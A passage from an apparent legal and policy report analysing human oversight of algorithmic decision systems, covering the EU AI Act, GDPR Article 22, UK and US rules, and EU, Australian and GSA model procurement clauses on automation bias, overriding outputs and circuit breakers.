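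Point (d) lets the overseer choose in each case whether to follow the system's output, whereas point (e) covers stopping the system itself. Reversing an output may need a separate technical function. For example, if a high score automatically stops a payment, the caseworker needs a way to release it. However, the text does not require overriding an output to be as easy as accepting it, and the Polish counsellors found overriding harder.

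A power to override also does not help with omission errors if nobody sees the unflagged cases. Point (a) comes closest to covering these cases because it includes detecting "unexpected performance", which would mean sampling the claims that the system let through.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides human oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In a public contract, the supplier is usually the provider and the buyer is usually the deployer. A buyer that puts its own name on a supplier's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can become a provider and take on the provider's heavier duties.

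The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Either party can make the other's work useless. The provider may build a button that releases a stopped payment, but agency rules may reserve it for managers who never open the files. If the provider leaves the button out, even an experienced caseworker with full authority can't release the payment.

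Neither article mentions time or caseload. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to check a file, but Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The provider could resolve this by setting a maximum caseload in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow. Few providers will want to tell customers that their product needs more staff, so a buyer who wants such a limit will probably have to ask for it.

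Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk under the Act's definition. Six months of logs may not be enough to measure over-reliance, because the right answer to a disputed benefit claim is sometimes known only after an appeal.

### When the duties apply

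None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to promote AI literacy among staff, weakened in July 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Oversight duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, recruitment and credit scoring |
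| 2 August 2028 | Oversight duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The new rules cover a system already in use on the relevant start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that introduces a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so another agency could buy the unchanged product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

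Medical AI may also have different duties. The Commission can limit parts of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, where existing product legislation gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must specify these limits by 2 August 2027, so a hospital cannot yet be sure exactly what Article 14 will require of a mammography system.

Of the duties already in force, the literacy duty comes closest to requiring training. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An agency could probably comply by running a course without testing whether its staff had learned to catch errors.

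The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, its system is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had finished only one standard, on quality management. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only a contract can settle whether human oversight of these systems is real. That is mostly right for Article 14, but the EU's data protection law already applies to many of the same decisions.

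### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

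Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person is involved in it, so an organisation may be tempted to involve someone in name only. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018, such involvement does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. By that standard, a Polish counsellor with five minutes per interview would be a doubtful safeguard, even with the power to change the profile.

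In December 2023, the CJEU addressed a related way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain its data about her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

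If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to give her a full explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

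The Court took this from the German court's description of how lenders behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Inferring reliance from outcomes has the same weakness as override logs. Suppose caseworkers stop payment on 95 of every 100 claims with high scores. If they would have stopped 94 of them on the file alone, the score made little difference, but if they would have stopped only 40, it effectively decided most of the rest. An agency could tell these situations apart by comparing decisions made with and without the score, and could use the result to defend itself or discover a problem.

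The judgment applies most directly to an agency that buys scores from an independent company. Many suppliers instead process data on the agency's behalf, which leaves the agency responsible for both the score and the decision. Responsibility for explaining them is then not split between two organisations, and the question is whether the agency's own staff are meaningfully involved.

According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the wording of the GDPR tests whether a person took part in the decision, while the AI Act requires effective oversight. Someone who monitors thousands of automated decisions and can step in may protect people better than someone who approves each one without reading it. The guidelines on meaningful involvement narrow this difference, but they focus on individual decisions, so following them would not expose a skewed selection of cases like the one in the Dutch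 benefits model.

A separate Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped this change by March 2026.

### The UK's 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's prohibition on solely automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When an organisation assesses whether involvement is meaningful, it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

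Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules remain much stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, and a disability-benefit claim would normally contain health data.

The definition therefore determines whether a claimant receives these safeguards. If a British agency has its staff confirm fraud scores in 20 seconds each and can pass this off as meaningful involvement, it owes the claimant none of the safeguards under these provisions. Admitting that the decisions are automated and having the staff review complaints instead would be more honest, and perhaps better for claimants.

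### Federal agencies in the United States

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Like the test in SCHUFA, this definition depends on how heavily people rely on the output. An agency that classifies its own system has an incentive to describe the output as one factor among many.

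Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. They must test a system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also train its operators and ensure human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

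The OMB memorandum's oversight requirement is less detailed than the European one and does not list what an overseer must be able to do. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a claimant can't rely on it as they could on a statute. But its duty to test before deployment applies now, while Article 14 is still a year away. An agency could use this testing to measure how its staff respond to the system's errors, as well as how often the system makes them. OMB has separate rules on how agencies buy AI.

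### The FDA and clinical decision support

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. Under a 2016 law, the software is not a device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, and the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion, so a mammography AI is still a device even if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations.

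The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. To support independent review, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, logic and clinical validation, along with missing data and other limits. It treats automation bias as a particular danger when decisions are urgent, because a clinician with no time to review the basis for a recommendation will tend to accept it. Software for time-critical decisions therefore normally still counts as a device. Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

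This approach recognises time pressure more clearly than the AI Act does. Its weakness is that clinicians who are able to review advice may not review it well. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians what had influenced a biased model, and the model still misled them. A developer can satisfy the review criterion with good documentation, without testing whether doctors notice mistakes.

The criterion also assumes that the software gives advice and a clinician then acts, but AI systems can now prepare orders that need only a click to confirm. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) treats this as a separate level of autonomy and proposes that a clinician should give explicit, informed authorisation for each order before it goes out. It places software that acts without such authorisation at a higher level still, and ties that software's authority to evidence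 from the setting where it runs.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies calling for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some protect officials' discretion to override, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. In experiments and in government offices, people defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling the two apart.

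Green argues that the policies are ineffective and also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that promises an official will catch an algorithm's mistakes can adopt one it would not trust to decide alone. When the official misses a mistake, she gets the blame, while the managers who bought the system and the company that built it are harder to hold to account.

Part of this criticism is hard to dispute. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people trust an AI system more when they learn that a human is involved, so a reviewer who catches nothing could still increase public trust. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". The law can also give organisations a more concrete reason to involve a human. Human involvement takes a decision outside Article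 22 of the GDPR and the corresponding British safeguards, and software can fall outside the FDA's control if its advice is reviewable. The AI Act is less open to this criticism because human involvement does not change a system's classification.

Green proposes that before an agency deploys a system, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could deploy the system only with democratic approval. For a fraud score, the evidence might be a trial in which caseworkers with normal workloads decide old claims, some containing planted errors, with and without the score.

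People can oversee algorithms effectively in some settings. Hotline workers in Allegheny County made up for many scores that were too low, while Polish counsellors and doctors misled by planted errors did much worse. The proposal does not depend on people always failing. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency has even more reason to find out whether its own oversight works before relying on it.

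### Whether oversight can be designed and tested

One reply to Green is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reviews research suggesting that effective oversight depends on the system's technical design, the people overseeing it and their working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the organisation as more important than the interface. The failures in government fit this view, since many of the officials had too little information, time or reason to disagree, all of which an employer can change.

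*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains that traditional compliance tests, such as checklists based on standards, cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a screen has an override button, but would have to observe people working on cases with known answers to find out whether they press it in the right ones. Even then, the result may not hold for another office with a heavier caseload.

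This reply brings its supporters close to Green's position. If an agency can test oversight, it is reasonable to ask for the results before people's benefits depend on it. The remaining dispute is mainly about who should bear the consequences when evidence is missing. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not use the system until it had the evidence. That protects people from a bad system but also delays a good one, and officials deciding without it in the meantime make mistakes too. Requiring public approval would add more delay, and a small council could hardly afford the kind of trial a national screening programme can. A limited pilot with independent checking might be a fair compromise for decisions the agency can quickly undo.

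### Contesting a decision

A second reply is that a person with authority serves purposes besides accuracy. A claimant may have a relevant fact that the form has no field for, such as the homelessness missing from the Polish questionnaire. She can explain it to an official, who can change the decision and give reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists a related condition for meaningful control, that people can trace a system's behaviour back to someone who understood it and could have influenced it. A reviewer no more accurate than the system could still serve these purposes, but only if free to reject its output.

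This is a good argument for human review when someone objects, but a weaker one for having an official approve every output. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a year and its staff spend five minutes approving each one, or about 833 hours in all. If 500 people appeal, the same hours would allow 100 minutes for each appeal, enough to read the file and call the claimant.

However, many people with a good case never appeal, and those who are ill or do not speak the language well may be the least likely to. An agency that moved all its staff to appeals would leave errors in unappealed cases uncorrected, so it would still need to check a sample of them. The people who hear appeals can also defer to the machine, so an appeal is an independent review only if they examine the evidence themselves.

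## What model contracts say about automation bias and override

Article 14 will not apply to a fraud score until December 2027 at the earliest, so a public body that wants the article's safeguards sooner must get them by contract. Governments have published model clauses for this purpose. The European and Australian clauses share much of their wording with the AI Act but require rather different things of suppliers.

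### The EU clauses for high-risk systems

Buyers of high-risk AI can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to their main contract as a schedule. The clauses are dated February 2025 and came out on 5 March, according to Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. They replaced an earlier version, and most of the changes only updated cross-references to match the final AI Act.

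The document has no official force. According to its disclaimer, it is a working document that does not reflect the Commission's official position, and anyone who uses it takes full responsibility. Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* quotes a description of the clauses as voluntary and not legally binding in themselves. They bind a supplier who signs a contract containing them, but the AI Act's requirements apply separately, so signing does not establish that the system complies with the Act.

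The clauses can be important while the Act's own duties are on hold, which could last until August 2030 for some public-sector systems. They would require the supplier to give the agency much the same safeguards from delivery until the contract ended. The buyer can also apply the clauses to an algorithm that does not count as AI under the Act, so they could cover a simple calculation like the one behind Robodebt.

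Article 7 of the clauses requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Before delivery, the supplier must build in measures that enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the five things that Article 14 of the AI Act lists. These include remaining aware of automation bias; disregarding, overriding or reversing an output; and halting the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

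The Commission also publishes a lighter set of clauses for systems outside the high-risk category. Article 14 does not apply to those systems, so the contract may be the only obligation on a supplier to make override possible.

### What the supplier has to enable

The supplier promises only to enable people to do these things, not that they will do them. Suppose a supplier delivers a fraud system with a warning about automation bias on the log-in page and a button that releases a stopped payment, and caseworkers then accept 60% of the wrong scores. The supplier can answer that the caseworkers were warned and could have pressed the button. The agency would have to argue that the measures were not "appropriate", or that nobody could oversee the system "effectively", and the clauses define neither word.

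The agency would find it much easier to prove a breach if the system had no button for releasing a stopped payment. A caseworker then couldn't reverse the output, and anyone could confirm this by trying. The duty to make override possible is therefore easier to enforce than the duty to keep people aware of automation bias, although both are in the same list.

"Remain aware" suggests that the awareness should last. A one-hour briefing at delivery would not help a caseworker who joined the agency two years later, but a software feature would reach her on her first day. Since the supplier must build the measures into the system and keep complying until the contract ends, a buyer can reasonably argue that a briefing alone is not enough. Elsewhere, the clauses list training as one way a supplier may deal with risks, but only "if applicable".

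The measures in Article 7 are for the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", but the article doesn't say who assigns that role. If an agency gives it to five managers, the supplier could arguably comply by giving an override button only to them, even if the 200 caseworkers who read the files have none. An agency that wants its caseworkers to have the button should name them as overseers in the contract.

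Article 7 is missing an explanation of how the supplier and the buyer divide the work of oversight. It refers to "either one or both of the following types of measures", but no list of types follows. The corresponding passage in the AI Act distinguishes measures that the provider builds in from measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. The clauses instead move directly to what the supplier must build in. However, the supplier must describe its oversight measures in the instructions for use, so the buyer may find its share of the work there.

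An optional paragraph requires the supplier to implement at least the measures listed in Annex F before delivery. Without this paragraph, the buyer has only the general standard of appropriate measures. The annex is blank except for an instruction to describe the technical and organisational measures that the supplier will take. The buyer could use it to require, for example, that a caseworker be able to release a stopped payment from the same screen that shows the score.

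Annex F has no place for the buyer's own measures, such as a maximum caseload or a rule on who may override the system. Those would have to go elsewhere in the contract or in the agency's internal policies. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier gets no extra fee for work that the clauses require, so completing the annex before inviting bids lets suppliers include the cost in their price. If the buyer adds a measure after signing, it will probably have to negotiate a change to the contract and pay for it.

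### Australia's bespoke systems

Australia published its first model clauses for buying AI on 17 March 2025. The Australian Government Solicitor's legal update, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (AGS, 2025), explains that the drafters had considered the AI Act and the EU model clauses. The Australian clauses already covered supplier guidance for the buyer's staff who oversee a system. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) points out that government agencies did not have to use them.

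Later that year, the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on buying technology, released a complete contract, the *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*. The document is marked version 1, and Pollock (2025), in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*, reported its release on 27 October 2025. The agency said it would update the template, so buyers should check for a later version before copying clause numbers from this one. Like the EU clauses, the template is guidance that buyers can adapt.

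The template has one set of terms for bespoke systems and for ready-made systems that the supplier installs, adapts and monitors for the buyer. It has another set for off-the-shelf products that the buyer adapts and monitors itself. All of these systems run as cloud services.

For bespoke systems, clause 45.1 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can effectively oversee and monitor it. The supplier must also give "relevant information and guidance" to the buyer's staff who oversee the system or make decisions with it. This guidance should make them aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output, and enable them to disregard, override or reverse it. The clause does not mark any of these requirements as optional.

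This covers more people than the EU wording because it expressly includes staff who use the system to make decisions. The 200 caseworkers would be entitled to guidance even if the agency had made only five managers responsible for oversight. The buyer still has to identify these staff in its statement of requirement, the part of the contract that specifies what it wants.

However, staff would get weaker support under the Australian clause. The EU clauses require measures inside the system that enable people to remain aware of automation bias. The Australian clause requires the supplier only to inform people of it, and a paragraph in a manual would probably be enough. The difference would matter most to staff who had read the manual months earlier or had never read it.

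The wording on override has a similar weakness. Under the EU clauses, measures that the supplier builds into the system enable staff to override it, whereas clause 45.1 relies on information and guidance. Guidance can't help a caseworker release a payment if the supplier never built a button for it. The agency could argue that a system without such a button cannot be effectively overseen. Listing the button in the statement of requirement would be safer, because clause 45.1 also obliges the supplier to comply with any oversight measures described there.

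A drafting note before clause 45.1 suggests two such measures. The system could remind users to analyse its outputs critically, or offer several outputs so that users can select the one they consider most accurate. The EU clauses give no such examples. The reminders may not help, since showing the word "Verify" on the screen made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment. Offering several outputs might suit a chatbot that summarises a claimant's letter, because the caseworker can compare each summary with the letter. It would be less useful for a fraud score. A caseworker who saw scores of 87 and 52 for the same claim would know the score was uncertain, but would have no basis for choosing between them until she had read the file.

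Another note recommends that the statement of requirement specify who is responsible for verifying the AI's outputs. Otherwise, the supplier may assume that the buyer's staff check every output, while the staff assume that the supplier has tested the system well enough to make checks unnecessary.

### Off-the-shelf products

Clause 39.1 contains the corresponding terms for off-the-shelf products. The supplier must still make effective oversight possible, but the buyer can leave out the paragraph on guidance for its staff. That paragraph does not mention over-reliance. The table shows what each group of staff should know or be able to do under the two clauses.

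| | Bespoke: buyer's staff | Bespoke: supplier's staff | Off the shelf: buyer's staff | Off the shelf: supplier's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Know about over-reliance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interpret the output | Yes | Optional | Optional | No |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Yes | Optional | Optional | No |

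Lighter duties make some sense for suppliers of off-the-shelf products. A company that sells the same software to hundreds of customers knows little about how each one uses it, and the buyer is responsible for adapting it. But a caseworker is no less likely to over-rely on a score because the agency bought the system ready-made. The agency may even need more help from the supplier, because its own staff did not take part in the design.

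Buyers can easily repair this omission by tailoring the template. An agency could keep the optional paragraph in clause 39.1 and add the sentence on over-reliance from clause 45.1. The supplier would then have to explain people's general tendency to over-rely on AI and how it might arise with this product, which it can do without knowing the agency's caseload or procedures.

The blanks in the table for the supplier's own staff matter less. On a bespoke system, the supplier's staff may watch for technical faults, and the buyer can choose whether they should also be able to override outputs. In a benefits system, there is good reason not to give them that power, because an engineer from outside the agency who could reverse the score on a claim could affect whether a person gets paid. The engineer should be able to report a suspicious score, but an official should decide the claim. If the supplier's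 staff check individual outputs, they are as exposed to automation bias as anyone else, and the buyer should add the missing point on over-reliance for them too.

Training is a separate and optional term in both parts of the template. It covers installing and using the system and anything else the buyer specifies, so an agency that wants a session on automation bias has to ask for it.

### Stopping the system and overriding one output

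The EU clauses list override and the stop button next to each other. The Australian template puts the power to stop the system in separate clauses, 38.4 for off-the-shelf products and 44.5 for bespoke systems. Both require a circuit breaker that can stop the system immediately. The buyer must be able to trigger it both by instructing the supplier and by using a control it can access directly. Direct access matters if something goes wrong when the supplier can't be reached, such as at night.

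The power to override a score and the circuit breaker, which stops the whole system, deal with different problems. Suppose a system scores 2,000 claims a week, and a broken data feed makes 300 of the scores too high. A caseworker who overrides one of those scores protects one claimant, and staff still have to spot the other 299 errors one by one. The circuit breaker prevents all 300 errors if someone uses it in time, but staff also lose 1,700 sound scores. Stopping the system would be disproportionate if the only error were a wrong score for one claimant with unusual income.

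The power to override a score and the power to stop the system also depend on different people noticing different things. A caseworker can override a score because something in the file contradicts it. To justify stopping the system, someone has to see that many scores are wrong for the same reason, and people who correct individual errors will not necessarily see this. In the heart-sound trial, for example, few physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, even though they were overriding many of its answers. An agency whose contract includes both powers still needs someone to look at the overrides together.

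Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. If high scores have automatically frozen 300 payments, the circuit breaker prevents further freezes, but someone must still release those 300. The power to reverse an output is therefore worth having alongside the power to stop the system. The EU clauses require the system to halt "in a safe state", which a buyer could read as covering frozen payments. The Australian clauses have no such phrase, so the buyer should specify what happens to unfinished cases.

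The Australian clauses also cover stops by the supplier. Under clause 38.4, a supplier who learns of an AI incident or hazard must stop an off-the-shelf system immediately and notify the buyer. For bespoke systems, the duty to stop is optional, and the buyer can extend it to malfunctions, unintended behaviour and breaches of the law. Clause 44.5 makes an exception if the supplier reasonably believes that stopping immediately would cause irreversible harm beyond the harm of letting the system run. The supplier must then contact the buyer at once to agree what to do.

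Clause 38.4 has no such exception, although an off-the-shelf system can be just as dangerous to switch off. A hospital might rely on an off-the-shelf tool to rank hundreds of waiting patients by urgency. If the tool ranks a few of them too low, switching it off without warning could delay treatment for many more while staff rebuild the list by hand. A hospital that buys such a tool on the off-the-shelf terms should consider copying the exception from clause 44.5.

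If an agency signs the off-the-shelf terms without any optional paragraphs, the supplier must let it shut down the whole system, but nothing in the oversight clause expressly covers deciding a single case differently from the system. This may do no practical harm if the system only gives advice, because the caseworker records her own decision and the score has no effect by itself. If the software acts on its own scores, she could have to choose between accepting a wrong result and stopping the system for everyone.

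### American federal terms

In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directs agencies to buy AI that suits its purpose and performs consistently. The memorandum binds agencies, not suppliers, so a supplier takes on duties to an agency's staff only if the contract includes them.

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other federal agencies can use. The first draft of its standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to give the government a way to implement "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If a system reasoned in several steps, retrieved documents or acted as an agent, it had to summarise the steps it took and link to its sources, with relevant excerpts.

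The draft did not mention automation bias or overriding an output. "Intervention" might include override, but a supplier could read it as the ability to stop the system. The detailed requirements all concerned what the system had done. They would have helped a caseworker check a chatbot's answer against its sources, if she opened them. But a list of sources can make an error more persuasive, as it did for the physicians in the chatbot study.

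Industry objected strongly to the draft for other reasons, and in June GSA issued a revised clause that covered only large language models (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final version took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

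Under the final clause, the government can suspend its use of a language model at any time. Earlier drafts allowed suspension until the supplier dealt with performance issues, so an agency no longer has to show that there is a problem. This is a legal right to stop using a product, whereas the Australian template requires a technical control that stops it. The right belongs to the government as the customer, so a caseworker who thinks a chatbot has misread a claim can't invoke it and wouldn't need to.

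According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies only where the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. A fraud score from a conventional statistical model would fall outside it, even though the score might affect claimants far more than a chatbot would. Suppliers must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model. This could help an agency configure oversight, but it does not require suppliers to inform staff about over-reliance. An agency that wants the first draft's wording on oversight should include it in its own contract.

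### Other templates and suppliers' own terms

American public bodies can also start from a template vendor agreement by the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, lists it alongside AI clauses from the Society for Computers and Law, a UK-based association of technology lawyers. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted in the Oregon State Bar's resource map, describes the Society's work as high-level guidance on how the AI Act affects contracts. Such guidance can alert a buyer to the need for an override term, but the buyer will still have to describe the function it wants.

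For off-the-shelf products, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide suggests a gap analysis, in which the buyer compares the supplier's standard licence with its own requirements. An agency could list an override button, guidance on over-reliance and the power to stop the system as requirements, then check whether the licence covers each one. The guide also warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A supplier should readily agree to explain automation bias, but adding a function to software it sells to hundreds of customers is a bigger request, so the buyer should check whether the function exists before choosing a product.

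The supplier's standard licence can also conflict with the contract. Software sometimes makes users click "I agree" before they can start work, and the terms might make them solely responsible for checking outputs. The Australian template makes such click-through terms unenforceable, and the final GSA clause takes precedence over any that conflict with it, so a caseworker who clicked "I agree" would not change what the supplier owes her agency.

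### Who owes what to whom

The table compares the main terms. "Core" means the template does not mark the term as optional, although a buyer can change it.

| Source and term | Who is bound | To do what | For whose staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 7 | Supplier | Build in measures that enable people to remain aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system | People assigned to oversight | Core |
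| European Commission, Annex F | Supplier | Implement the specific measures that the buyer lists | People assigned to oversight | Optional |
| Digital Transformation Agency, clause 45.1 (bespoke) | Supplier | Give guidance so that people are informed of over-reliance and able to override | Buyer's staff who oversee the system or decide with it | Core |
| Digital Transformation Agency, clause 39.1 (off the shelf) | Supplier | Give guidance so that people are able to override; over-reliance not mentioned | Buyer's staff who oversee the system or decide with it | Optional |
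| Digital Transformation Agency, clauses 38.4 and 44.5 | Supplier | Provide a circuit breaker | The buyer as an organisation | Core |
| GSA, first draft | Supplier | Provide a means of oversight, intervention and traceability | The government | Core, but GSA has replaced the draft |
| Final GSA clause, as described by Will | Supplier must accept suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | The government | Core where the clause applies |

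Every duty in the second column falls on the supplier. Article 7 does not require the public body to appoint competent overseers, give them time or let them disagree with the system, and clauses 39.1 and 45.1 do not require the Australian buyer to do so. This is natural because buyers use these documents to obtain promises from suppliers, but it means a buyer can sign an excellent override clause without changing how its own staff work.

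The EU clauses require logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system. For off-the-shelf products, the Australian template requires logs that can record the AI's decisions and outputs. Neither expressly requires a record of what the official decided after seeing the output. The agency may have that information in its own case-management system, but it will struggle to count overrides if those records and the AI logs don't share a case number.

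### Where an employee's authority comes from

A contract binds the agency and the supplier that sign it, but the caseworker is not a party. The supplier can give her an override button and explain how to use it, but only her employer or the law can authorize her to use it.

Suppose an agency requires caseworkers to follow any fraud score of 90 or more unless a manager agrees otherwise. A caseworker opens a claim with a score of 93 and finds payslips that explain the suspicious income. The software lets her release the payment, so the supplier has done what it promised. But if she releases it without asking a manager, she breaks the agency's rule, and the override clause in the supplier's contract will not protect her from discipline.

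The clauses concern her ability to override the system, and they do not oblige her to use it either. If she reads the payslips and accepts the score anyway, neither she nor the supplier has breached the contract. Any duty to override a wrong output has to come from outside the contract, perhaps from an agency instruction or from the law under which she decides claims, which in common-law countries requires her to exercise her own judgment. A doctor also has professional duties to the patient, which apply whatever the hospital has agreed with a software company.

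An agency could promise in the contract to give its staff the authority and time to override the system. But it would owe that promise to the supplier, so a caseworker could not normally enforce it. The supplier would have little reason to sue a customer for overworking its staff, and would be more likely to use the broken promise as a defence, arguing that a wrong decision was the agency's fault. When Article 26 of the AI Act applies, the law will require deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary authority, which is a firmer basis than a promise to a supplier.

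An override clause can also help the supplier argue that the agency is responsible for accepting an output its staff could have rejected. A licence term protected the developer in a similar way in the Alabama wrongful-death case. A public buyer that obtains the power to override should therefore expect to answer for how its staff use it, and has more reason to give them instructions.

Such instructions can be short. The day Pollock reported the release of the Australian template, he also described the Digital Transformation Agency's plan to use AI to assess companies' applications to join a supplier panel. Under the plan, a human evaluator also scores every application the AI scores. If the two scores are close, the AI's assessment supports the decision. If they differ significantly, or if a case study in the application is rated unacceptable, the agency sets the AI's score aside and a second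 person reviews the application. If the two people still can't agree, the chair of the evaluation decides.

Unlike any of the model clauses, this procedure specifies when evaluators should disregard the AI's score and who decides next. A large difference between the two scores automatically triggers the second review, so no evaluator has to take a personal risk by disagreeing with the AI. The procedure works only if evaluators give their own scores before they see the AI's. Otherwise, anchoring could bring the scores close enough together to prevent the review. The procedure also misses errors that the AI and the evaluator share, because closely matching scores don't trigger a review.

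An employer's rules can also make overriding harder than the software does, as Allegheny County's approval rule for mandatory labels did. Even a supplier that had signed every clause in the table could not have changed that rule, because the county set it.

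## Turning an override clause into terms a buyer can test and enforce

A buyer can list the oversight measures it wants in Annex F of the EU clauses, but the annex is blank. The procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells sees this problem throughout the document, arguing that the clauses mostly pass the AI Act's duties down to the supplier and leave the practical content to annexes or to technical standards that do not exist yet. He calls the clauses an "empty regulatory shell", although he grants that Article 7 usefully describes the minimum that human oversight should involve.

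He worries mainly about who will fill in the annexes. A buyer with little expertise will probably accept whatever terms suit the supplier. The few buyers who could write demanding annexes would gain little from the clauses, and the rest may believe that signing the clauses has solved the problem. He first made this argument about the 2023 version and repeated it after the 2025 revision.

The clauses from the Society for Computers and Law have a similar weakness. Many of the duties in their customer-friendly version depend on "Good Industry Practice", which the parties must define themselves. Sanchez-Graells points out that a supplier could agree to the customer-friendly wording and then weaken it through the definition.

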